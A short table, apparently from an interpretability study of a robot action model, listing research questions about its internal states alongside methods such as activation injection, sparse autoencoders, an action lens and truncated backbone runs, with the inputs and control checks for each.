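| Do a layer's states carry a whole task? | Injection from another episode | Starting noise and recorded time step | Play back the recorded actions without the policy |
| Which recurring patterns make up a state? | Sparse autoencoder, token by token | Layer and denoising step | Let the robot act on the reconstruction, and switch off random features that are equally active |
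| What velocity does a middle layer of the expert suggest? | Action lens | Observation and noisy chunk, preferably at the first step | Confirm that the last layer gives the model's own velocity |
| What would the robot do if the backbone stopped early? | Expert run on truncated states | Observation, noise and number of steps | Fill the missing layers from an unrelated scene |
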